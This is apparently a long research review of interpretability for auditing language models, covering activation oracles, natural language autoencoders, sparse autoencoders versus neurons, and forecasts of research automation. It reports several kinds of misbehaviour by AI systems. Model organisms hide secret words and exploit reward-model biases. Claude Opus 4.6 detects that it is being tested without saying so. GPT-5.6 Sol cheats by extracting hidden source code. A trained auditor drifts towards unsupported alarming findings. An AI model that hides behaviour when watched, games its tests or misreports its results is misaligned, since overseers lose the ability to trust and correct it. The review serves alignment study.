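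They then tested whether the oracles could uncover information that a model conceals. In one test, a model gives hints about a word, such as "moon", but has learned never to say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. In another test, a model follows an encoded instruction without revealing it, and the oracle scored 59% against 52%. In all four kinds of test, the oracle matched or beat the best white-box method, and in three it matched or beat the best method of any kind.

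These tests compared one method with another. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two versions of the question for each test and reported the one that did better. An agent, by contrast, has to decide when to consult the oracle, what to ask and whether to believe the answer. Barez and colleagues report that Karvonen and others (2026), in a further study, found no clear gain for interpretability agents from current white-box tools such as activation oracles.

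A tool for agents should be compared with an agent that lacks the tool. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) does this by measuring how much each tool improves an agent's predictions. This baseline is harder to beat than another white-box method, because an agent without an oracle can try many prompts and follow up on odd answers. The oracle therefore has to supply something the agent could not easily get by asking. In the three secret-keeping tests, the best black-box method was to have the model complete a user's message that began "The secret is", and the oracle did no better than this on at least one test.

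A result of "no clear gain" doesn't rule out a small gain, or a large one on a few behaviours, like the jump from 1 success to 14 on AI regulation. But it gives little support to the idea that agents will find hidden problems more reliably once they have an oracle.

### Where white-box tools have helped

The best evidence of a gain comes from the same model organism that the 2025 agents investigated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their agents a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which is made from two copies of the model under study. The first turns an activity vector h into a short text z. The second sees only the text and tries to rebuild the vector, producing ĥ. Training reduces the average squared error,

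L = E‖h − ĥ‖²

so the text has to carry the information that was in the vector. The finished NLAs recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activity. Unlike an oracle, an NLA needs no questions with known answers for its main training.

The agents, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the root cause of the model's odd behaviour: it had learned about documented biases in reward models and was exploiting them. In a typical success, an agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read the NLA's descriptions of the model's activity. Some of these descriptions identified the chocolate as an example of a known reward-model bias. Agents with an NLA could find the root cause without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. Agents with a new SAE that was not trained on the invented documents did no better than agents without an SAE. The SAE had features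 for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for the idea that connected them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had some advantages an ordinary auditor would lack. They read the layer where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias, and the output of an NLA on a later layer did not mention reward models. They also changed the scoring rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, because the old rules had favoured evidence from training data. That change is defensible, but it makes the results harder to compare with those of earlier tools.

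The NLA helped agents see what the odd behaviours had in common, but it did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found. When agents could search just the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, they found the answer almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing.

The same tool has helped people investigate faults that nobody planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. This led researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

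Shone and Dunlap (2026) report another positive result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a paper from the Anthropic Fellows Program. They work with single neurons, which need no extra training before use and which they argue are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. They compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning, and look for the neurons responsible for the new behaviour.

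They applied this to three kinds of model organism. Some had backdoors, meaning behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Others misbehaved more widely after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, and a third kind had picked up a trait from data that seemed unrelated to it. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, and they built auditing methods that find the behaviour from the model's weights. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

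Their method needs a copy of the model from before the change, so it suits a developer checking its own fine-tuning better than an outsider examining a finished product. It may also benefit from the way researchers make model organisms. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning alters a small, interpretable part of a model, which could make the behaviour easier to find than one that developed gradually during ordinary training. They cite an earlier agent with the same advantage. It compared activity before and after fine-tuning and identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than prompting did.

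### Weak tools, unskilled agents or easy tests

Perhaps white-box tools add so little because they are not yet good enough. One oracle names the secret word only 21% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could raise or lower their own oracles' scores by 10%, and that the oracles made up confident answers. NLAs also invent details, though these usually fit the general subject. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an auditor could set aside an oracle's doubtful answers if its stated confidence were accurate, but some confident errors would remain.

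Training that seems likely to improve these tools can make them worse. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles trained on activity from models that were keeping a word secret. The oracles developed blind spots for the hidden words, which an ordinary oracle could still recover from the same models.

If weak tools are the problem, it makes sense to pay for better ones and judge them early by whether they help an agent. Training one more oracle costs little, so agents could soon try hundreds of designs, but they would need a test that a useless oracle can't pass. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a promising test, which gives an oracle activity from the same words in different contexts and checks whether its answers change. If they don't, the oracle is probably just reading the words, which an agent can do for itself. There is less reason to build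 very large oracles before oracles pass such tests, although Transluce's *Research* page already lists an August 2026 project to scale them to trillion-parameter models.

Weak tools can't explain all of AuditBench's results, because the agent also wasted good evidence. In two-thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never used it. When it used prefilling, it often supplied words the model would probably have written anyway. Adding a helper raised success with text completion from about 35% to 58% without changing the underlying method.

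Agents can learn some of this skill. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Haiku 4.5 to investigate models with hidden behaviours written into their instructions. Under the first two scoring schemes, it learned bad habits such as producing alarming findings or stating conclusions it hadn't established. Training worked better when a judge compared pairs of investigations and half of the practice used models without hidden behaviours, to teach calibration. The trained auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and reported hidden behaviours in almost none of the models that had none. Its skill also transferred to AuditBench's models.

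Sheshadri and colleagues expect that helpers and detailed instructions may matter less as agents improve, which is a reason not to spend much on them for today's agents. But better agents won't necessarily get more out of white-box tools. Rosu and Wang's auditor learned to run careful experiments on a model's answers, and an agent that questions models more skilfully needs an SAE less. Training agents to use white-box tools would require many models with known secrets, including secrets that questioning alone doesn't reveal.

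The remaining possible explanation, that the tests are too easy, holds for part of AuditBench. Some behaviours, such as flattery, are visible in ordinary answers, so conversation finds them and the other tools have nothing to add. If easy tests were the main explanation, white-box tools should have helped most on the hardest models, but they helped most on the easiest. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that how well interpretability methods work on a model organism depends strongly on how researchers trained it. A tool's score on one set of models may therefore overstate or understate how well it works on the models that companies release.

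A more persuasive version of this objection is that most of these tests measure the wrong thing. All of AuditBench's behaviours appear in what a model writes, so a patient questioner could in principle find any of them. The NLA instead helped to show what the model knew about its own behaviour, and to detect when Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, it found signs of this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote the suspicion down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that asking the model afterwards might also work, but that depends on the model answering honestly.

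Developers increasingly have such questions. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand models completely to safety uses that could produce results within 18 months. Two of its priorities are tracing the causes of bad behaviour and detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words. The second is becoming more urgent as written reasoning reveals less. The NLA results give some support to this choice, but much less to buying white-box tools as a general way of finding bad behaviour.

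Better test models would be useful whichever explanation is right, and people can start building them now. Some should have secrets that never appear in conversation, and some should acquire their behaviour through long, varied training. The models that Sheshadri and colleagues have released could also help to separate the explanations. The published results come from a single small auditor, Haiku 4.5, and someone could repeat the experiment with one of today's strongest agents, with and without the SAE and the oracle. If the stronger agent gained more from the tools than Haiku 4.5 did, that would suggest that the agent's skill was the limit. If it did better overall but still gained nothing from the tools, funders would have good reason to look for different tools rather than fund more features for the current ones.

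## Which early investments keep their value

Once agents do most interpretability research, some of what people built beforehand will still be useful and some will not. The carry-over c puts one number on the useful share, but that number must be very different for an SAE trained on one model, a set of test problems and a person who has learned to judge experiments. It also overstates the benefit of anything agents could easily make again. If b is the share of the surviving work that agents could cheaply rebuild, a team-year of early work saves

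c′ = c(1 − b)

team-years later. Half of a software library might still run after two years (c = 0.5). But if a coding agent could rewrite four-fifths of that half in a day (b = 0.8), each team-year spent on the library has saved only a tenth of a team-year.

SAEs are the best test case for how long a method stays useful, because researchers spent years on them and some later measured the benefit.

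### What SAEs were good for

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. It hoped they would turn any activity in a model into a readable list of concepts, which would have made many other problems easier. The team judged its progress by how accurately an SAE rebuilt the model's activity and how few features it needed to do so. A common way to train SAEs combines both aims in one quantity, which training makes as small as possible:

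L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + …)

Here h is the original activity, ĥ is the rebuilt version, each α is the strength of one feature (never negative), and λ sets the penalty for using many features at once.

The team found designs that did better by this standard, and SAEs still worked when researchers applied them to much larger models. But perfect reconstruction was unrealistic, and nobody knew how small the error had to be before an SAE became a reliable guide to the model.

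In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that when the best SAEs' reconstruction replaces a language model's real activity at a single layer, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Studying a circuit with SAEs could do more damage, because a circuit runs through several layers. Most papers made the damage look small by reporting it as a change in loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements take the most compute. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, agreed with the point but thought the conversion to compute was hard to do accurately.

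The team learned more when it tested SAEs on practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would perform better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false. Results were similarly poor on unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model.

SAEs also failed to beat a simpler method in Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's existing tests had found no misaligned behaviour, because the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction representing this recognition from the model's activity, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. The direction came from ordinary steering methods, and SAE features did no better, despite the hope that they would provide cleaner directions for this purpose.

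SAEs did help researchers find things they weren't looking for. Researchers used them to discover that models represent whether they know about a person or thing, to observe models planning ahead without writing the plan down, and to help extract a hidden goal. The DeepMind team concluded that SAEs are powerful for exploring a model, but that collecting examples works better when a researcher already knows what to study. The team moved most of its effort elsewhere because it thought SAEs were useful, but not enough to justify how much the field was investing in them.

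It reached this conclusion without waiting for better agents. For much of 2024, it had lacked a practical task on which an SAE could do worse than a simpler method. Comparisons with simpler methods have kept their value better than the SAEs have, because any new method still has to beat the same ones.

### Goodfire's return to neurons

Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* introduced an app, built on an SAE, in which people make and edit pictures by changing an image model's activity. The company also released the SAE. In October 2026, Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had mostly not needed SAEs. He says researchers can understand most neurons directly, and that they turned to SAEs because they had misread a few early examples.

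Cammarata had helped produce the most influential of those examples. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found that in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, a car detector fed into a set of neurons that otherwise detected dogs. They interpreted this as superposition, in which the network stores "car" in a combination of unrelated neurons for later layers to read out. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads the combination. He never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published one.

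He also retrained InceptionV1 with now-standard design improvements, without changing its size or training data. This raised the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret from almost none to 99% to 100%. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for cars in general where a larger network has several for particular kinds. If networks packed unrelated concepts together when they ran out of room, the small versions should have been the hardest to interpret.

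Early results for language models were discouraging. When Anthropic studied a small model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In OpenAI's labelling project the same year, which Cammarata started, GPT-4's descriptions explained more than half the variation in activity for only 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons. But his preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model, found that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

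A pole is one of the two directions in which a neuron can be active. In models like Qwen, a neuron's activation a is the product of two numbers,

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

where x is the input to the neuron and g and u are two sets of learned weights. The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones close to zero, so the first factor works like a gate. When the gate is open, the second factor can still make the activation strongly positive or strongly negative. Counting by poles is reasonable, since later parts of the model can tell the two directions apart, but it means that a neuron with two unrelated jobs, one in each direction, counts as clean.

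Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to the way neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might take it for an arbitrary mixture. Weak tools also added to the confusion. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated jobs because the software analyzed only the preceding text, while the neuron was often predicting that the next word would be "boat". He warns that the 90% figure is only a rough guide because it depends on how much weak activity one includes and what counts as one job.

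### How agents described the neurons

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's technical companion, appeared in November. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many separate blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word).

They first tested how many of the neurons in those experts matter at any moment. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. A neuron therefore has most of its influence when its activation is extreme, above roughly the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, so a description of only those moments covers most of what the neuron does.

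Next, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output. They grouped cases with similar connections and called each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron that responded to Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. A labeller given only text excerpts would have seen two unrelated subjects, but the connections show how the model uses the neuron in each case.

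Agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions by giving them to another model, which had no other information about the neurons.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell a passage on which the neuron fires from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Simulate the neuron's strong activity, token by token | Restored 73% of the restorable damage |
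| Write text that activates the neuron | Stronger activity than anything in a 10-billion-token corpus |

In the simulation test, the researchers switched the neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its activations with ones simulated from its description. Even the best possible simulation could undo only part of the damage, and the descriptions recovered 73% of what was recoverable. This is a much better test than matching labels to text, because a description gets credit only if it captures activity that the rest of the model uses.

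The writing test is also hard to pass by luck. An agent that had only noticed a coincidence in its examples would be unlikely to write text that activates the neuron more strongly than the strongest example in 10 billion tokens. However, the test shows more about the centre of a neuron's range than about its edges, because one extreme case is enough to pass.

The 95% result is the least impressive of the three, because random text rarely comes close to a neuron's subject. It would also be far too low for a safety monitor. Suppose a neuron fires on 1% of passages and the 5% error rate is the same whether or not it fires. Among 10,000 passages, the description would correctly flag 95 of the 100 on which the neuron fires and wrongly flag 495 others, or about five false alarms for every correct detection.

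### Whether the networks are really clean

The essay drew objections before the technical results were out. MIT Technology Review interviewed its author and reported the views of several sceptics in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Potts thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on alignment theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the top models work internally and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but saw no significant change to the overall state of interpretability. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far. He does not regard the result as a full solution, and he accepts that nobody yet knows how much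 combinations of neurons matter.

The November tests are some evidence that this is more than a hunch, because the descriptions could have failed them. They are a much weaker reply to Hilton. There is no agreed unit for measuring 0.01% of a model, but his point doesn't depend on the number, since someone could know what every neuron responds to and still be unable to explain why a model lied.

A later study, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured the size of that gap. It took the 2.9% rise in loss as a fixed allowance and measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within it. In the four families of dense models (those without mixture-of-experts layers), larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

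| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

A person reading one neuron description every ten seconds would need 33 days without sleep to get through the neurons that the largest Gemma model uses on a single token. Even if every description were right, people would depend on agents to determine which neurons mattered and what they did together.

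The model that Goodfire tested also looks less sparse when the count includes the neurons in its one always-on expert, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. inneratom-ai found that their rule then keeps about 18% of the active neurons, compared with 7.8% in the original result, although a better way of choosing neurons reduces this to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent specialisation came from the router, which sends each expert only certain kinds of token. No one has yet checked for this effect in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

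The choice of text also matters because safety researchers mainly want to anticipate what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, as testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. Descriptions that work on ordinary documents may fail on jailbreaks, nonsense, system prompts or patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. The post suggests asking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. AuditBench's agents often did no better with white-box tools than with ordinary conversation, so neuron descriptions could easily fail this test too, although neurons have already helped with some audits.

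Another result suggests that ordinary networks leave plenty of room for improvement. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model trained with a limit on how many neurons can be active at once. GPT-4o mini labelled 100 of the model's neurons, then used the labels to sort texts by whether they activate a neuron, with 86.6% accuracy. This was 43% better than for an ordinary model with the same loss, which implies about 61% accuracy for the ordinary model, where guessing would give 50%. Either the ordinary model's neurons are not clean, or a weak one-shot labeller misses structure that Goodfire's agents would find. Running those agents on both models would help show which.

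### Wasted years or necessary guidance

If Cammarata is right about neurons, the field arguably wasted much of its work on SAEs, since it spent about three years building translations of neurons it could have read directly. Some of the improvement also came from outside interpretability. InceptionV1's last layer became readable through changes that engineers had adopted to help deep networks learn. Paleka's advice to postpone engineering-heavy research would have served someone well who stopped work in 2023 and came back in 2026, because they would have found cleaner networks and agents ready to describe the neurons.

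But the agents had not worked out that neurons were the right units. Most of the language-model agents described earlier labeled SAE features because people had set them to, and they didn't ask whether features were the right thing to label. That doubt came from a person who went back to a circuit he had found seven years earlier and spent many months watching how neurons develop. An agent that took its ideas from published research would have repeatedly encountered the superposition account. This doesn't prove that an agent couldn't have made the discovery, because none of these studies asked one to question its units. Still, if people had left interpretability entirely to agents in 2023, the agents might well have labeled billions of SAE features without questioning whether features were the right units.

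Both accounts seem right about different parts of the work. A trained SAE and its labels apply to one layer of one model. Anthropic's 30 million features describe Claude 3 Sonnet, which is many versions old, and nobody needs them to decide whether to release a model today. The tests and findings have lasted longer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which came out nine months before the Goodfire essay, found that circuits made of neurons perform as well as SAE circuits of the same size. Part of its evidence came from checking neurons against earlier findings from cross-layer transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs and imitate whole layers of neurons. The neurons reproduced those findings.

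The SAEs themselves may keep some value, because researchers also need to study parts of a model other than its neurons. Each layer of a language model reads from and writes to a shared channel called the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models to compress extra concepts into that channel but not into their neurons. She argues that the channel needs compression much more, and that compressing everything would create too much interference. If each neuron had several functions, one would also expect a method that splits a model's weights into working parts to find more parts than neurons, but she notes that it finds fewer. If she is right, researchers will still need something like an SAE to read the residual stream, even if they can read neurons without one.

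It is hard to tell in advance which ideas will last. In late 2025 the DeepMind team suggested prioritizing topics that had stayed relevant for years across different kinds of network, and gave superposition as its example. Less than a year later, one of the people who had introduced superposition argued that the idea had been a mistake.

### Tools built for agents

Barez's January 2026 agenda from Oxford describes one kind of infrastructure that people could build for agents now. The system has three parts: the model that an expert wants to question, an "investigator" that answers questions in English about that model's activity, and an agent that chooses the tools. Suppose a doctor asks why the model advised against surgery, and the investigator reports that the patient's hair colour had some influence. The doctor tells the system to remove that influence. The agent decides which part of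 the model to change and how, permanently edits the weights, and questions the investigator again to check whether the influence is gone.

The agenda divides this process into eight research questions, from forming a hypothesis to checking that a correction is safe. Forming the right hypothesis can be difficult. For example, a neuron that is active for a 72-year-old patient might represent age or medical risk, so suppressing it to remove an age bias could also remove legitimate caution. The agent would therefore test the neuron on a young patient with many risk factors and an old patient with few.

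Some parts of this plan would keep their value much longer than others. The list of tools is the most likely to become outdated. It assigns SAEs to single concepts and transcoders to the computation inside a layer's neurons, but Goodfire's results suggest that an agent might now do some of that work without either. Barez gives each tool a defined input and output, so a new tool can replace it. The investigator has to be retrained to read each new model, but this should take little compute, as it does for activation oracles. Corrections to the weights are lost when the developer replaces the model.

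The record of questions and corrected answers may be the most durable part. Barez suggests that if 20 experts each worked on their own copy of a model, someone could combine their records and use them to train later models. An agent can't easily reproduce that record, because it consists of mistakes that doctors or lawyers noticed in the model's answers. The agenda is still a proposal, though, and no one has yet built a working system to test how many such corrections experts would make or whether they would agree with one another.

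Ordinary software has lasted reasonably well. For example, vision agents still use versions of MAIA's tools. But software is what agents are best at writing, so a team that builds a tool now will probably benefit from it mainly before the automation date.

### Tests and model organisms

A test keeps its value as long as its answer is correct and unknown to the agent taking it. Networks built from known programs should therefore stay useful as tests for longer than published circuits. Barez proposes using such artificial cases to measure whether an agent recovers the right function, such as age or risk, and how many experiments it needs.

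Model organisms have a mixed record. Human teams, the agents of July 2025 and the NLA agents of 2026 all investigated the same model that exploits reward-model biases, which is a long period of use for a research model. It is now a weaker test because several well-known papers describe its secret, and an auditor trained on them may recognise its habit of adding chocolate to recipes. The DeepMind team also leaves constructed model organisms off its list of dependable starting points, along with toy models and GPT-2, because a researcher can too easily end up studying quirks that real models don't share. The team makes exceptions for projects with a strong reason to use them, and it cites the hidden-goal game as a good test of understanding.

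The method for building a model organism should stay useful after the model itself is outdated. AuditBench's 14 hidden behaviours and its two ways of training them into a model would work on a newer model, and an agent could do most of the retraining. People would still need to choose hidden behaviours that matter and keep some of them private.

### Trained people

Agents can't shorten the years it takes a person to become a good judge of interpretability research, so training has to start before that judgement is needed. The DeepMind team's researchers gave up on fully reverse-engineering models but now use the skills, tools and research judgement they had developed on other safety problems, which is some evidence that training keeps its value even when a method loses its own. inneratom-ai retested the sparsity figures of Tigges and colleagues within three weeks, which would have been much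 harder for someone who first had to learn how to measure a neuron's importance.

Training can also pass on mistakes. Cammarata writes that a few examples of superposition convinced much of the field, himself included, and the car circuit stood for years before he reexamined it. The DeepMind team admits to another shared habit, preferring sophisticated techniques to simple ones that work. A larger field whose members all learned the same assumptions would be less useful for checking agents than a smaller one with some disagreement.

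### Rough values for carry-over

Nobody has measured carry-over directly. The values below are judgements based on these cases, for work done now with automation about two years away.

| Early investment | Still useful (c) | Cheap for agents to rebuild (b) | Net carry-over (c′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained SAEs and labels for one model | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Software and tools | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.10 |
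| New ways of dividing models into parts | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Model organisms | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Tests with known answers | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| Trained people | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.64 |

A new method usually either survives almost whole or drops out of use, so c = 0.3 for methods means something like a 30% chance of survival. A large bet on a single method is therefore risky, and the same money is better spent on several small bets that face practical tests within months. The value of b for methods could be far too low if agents learn to question their own starting assumptions, or too high if Goodfire's experience is typical.

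Most of these values are below the 0.5 in the earlier example, which strengthens the case for postponing work that yields only tools or findings. Tests and trained people also raise the verified share, which is probably their larger benefit, but net carry-over doesn't include it.

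## How much research agents can lead, and how soon

The carry-over values above assume that agents will be doing most interpretability research in about two years. *Prospects for Alignment Automation*, the 2025 proposal for scoring methods by what they help predict, forecasts a 66% chance that agents will be able to do open-ended interpretability research, including developing new paradigms, sometime between 2027 and 2030.

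### A forecast from task length

The forecast extrapolates from time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates horizons mainly from software tasks and has found that they grow exponentially. If the horizon is H today and doubles every d days, it will reach a target T after

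days = d × log₂(T/H)

The proposal's guess is that new paradigms need a horizon of 40 to 1,000 hours, or between one week and six months of full-time work, and that the doubling time d is between 100 and 250 days. When the proposal appeared in early 2025, the best models had a horizon of about one hour. Getting from there to 40 hours takes 5.3 doublings, and getting to 1,000 takes 10. The fastest case takes 530 days (5.3 × 100) and ends in September 2026, and the slowest takes 2,500 days (10 × 250) and ends in early 2032. Both extremes are unlikely, so the forecast's interval is narrower. Middle values of 200 hours and 158 days give July 2028.

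Since then, growth has been near the fast end of the range. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 for 2024 and 210 over the longer run. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. That is 3.5 doublings in 15 months, or about one every 130 days.

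However, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same method. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure. Excluding those attempts raises the estimate to 71 hours, and counting them as successes raises it to more than 270 hours. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The table repeats the calculation from June 2026 for doubling times of 100 to 250 days.

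| Horizon in June 2026 | Reaches 40 hours | Reaches 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours (low end of the interval) | April 2027 to July 2028 | July 2028 to September 2031 |
| 11.3 hours (cheating counts as failure) | December 2026 to September 2027 | April 2028 to November 2030 |
| 71 hours (cheating left out) | Already reached | July 2027 to February 2029 |

With METR's standard figure and the same middle values as before, the date is April 2028, three months earlier than in the original calculation. The forecast has held up well so far, at least for horizons.

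Errors in the horizons probably matter less than they seem to. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A factor of 2.3 moves the dates in the table by only four to ten months. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so models' horizons grew through that range unusually easily. The best models were already past it by the 2025 forecast.

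A more serious problem is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that models complete with 80% success on benchmarks and in companies' internal work. An extrapolation from METR's data puts this horizon at 26.7 hours for the leading models in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Comparing the same models shrinks the gap to 33 and 41 times. The 80% threshold may also exaggerate the gap, because some real requests are impossible. If 15% of them are, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall.

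The gap is much smaller at 50% success. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents, working without help, had completed 46% of the two- to four-hour research tasks people gave them in October. If that means a horizon of about three hours, the same middle values give May 2029 instead of April 2028, and the full range runs from October 2027 to July 2032.

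Even a correct horizon helps only if interpretability research is the kind of work that horizons measure. The 2025 proposal relies on automatic checks of progress, and it finds no reason to expect areas of alignment without such checks to be automated on the same schedule. It also points out that if some of a researcher's hours could have run in parallel, only the longest sequence of steps that had to be done in order should count. The 1,000-hour figure could therefore be too high. But Cammarata spent many months watching neurons develop before he rejected superposition, and it is hard to see how a hundred agents could have divided that work.

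### Research with a clear score

The best evidence that agents can do research without human ideas comes from safety research outside interpretability. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten alignment failures to correct, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). For each failure, four librarian agents surveyed the literature, and then five researcher agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each researcher proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour. The researcher then received a score and posted the results for the others to read.

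The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect performance the method closed on each benchmark:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The overall score was the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 40%. The agents therefore had to improve on every benchmark. They never saw the test examples, and an extra benchmark they didn't know about tested whether the improvement was general.

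The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. For all seven, the agents found a better method than the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour each, and the researchers were paid $150.

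The comparison favored the agents, and Chen and colleagues don't present it as an equal contest. The researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for damage to the model's general abilities. Some of those ideas might have worked after one round of feedback. The check was also weak. With the winning methods, models scored lower on following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but the methods passed because the samples were too small to rule out chance.

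A comparison between two sets of runs is more relevant to the timing question. In thirty runs the agent had to implement a human idea faithfully before trying anything else, and in another thirty it chose its own starting idea. The two sets performed about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

But all the agents had read a survey of human research. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed one 2023 technique, and in a single trial without the survey, the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. The agents depended on published human ideas, and an additional one did not help them. An agent looking for a new interpretability paradigm has less published work to draw on, and that work may mislead it, as with superposition.

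Agents can propose more original methods when a second model rejects proposals that aren't novel enough. With this check, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas scored 36 and 41. In open-ended tests, the novel method did much better than the usual one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model correct a stronger one. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Opus 4.8 and brought its alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 could choose only the training data, and the score covered only the same ten failures.

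An earlier Anthropic study is a reason for caution. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model under a weak one's supervision. They did better than two human researchers, who, according to The Next Web, had recovered 23% of the performance lost to weak supervision in a week. The Decoder reported that the advantage vanished when Anthropic tried the agents' approach on a production model.

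### Why this is harder in interpretability

The agents could try 150 methods because software scored each one soon after its half-hour of training. Experts in the study by Bai and colleagues needed 2.2 hours per project, and at that rate one person would take about eight weeks to check 150 interpretability projects. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise a single benchmark, the results didn't generalise, so interpretability researchers would need several independent measures of whether an explanation is good. They don't yet fully trust any single measure.

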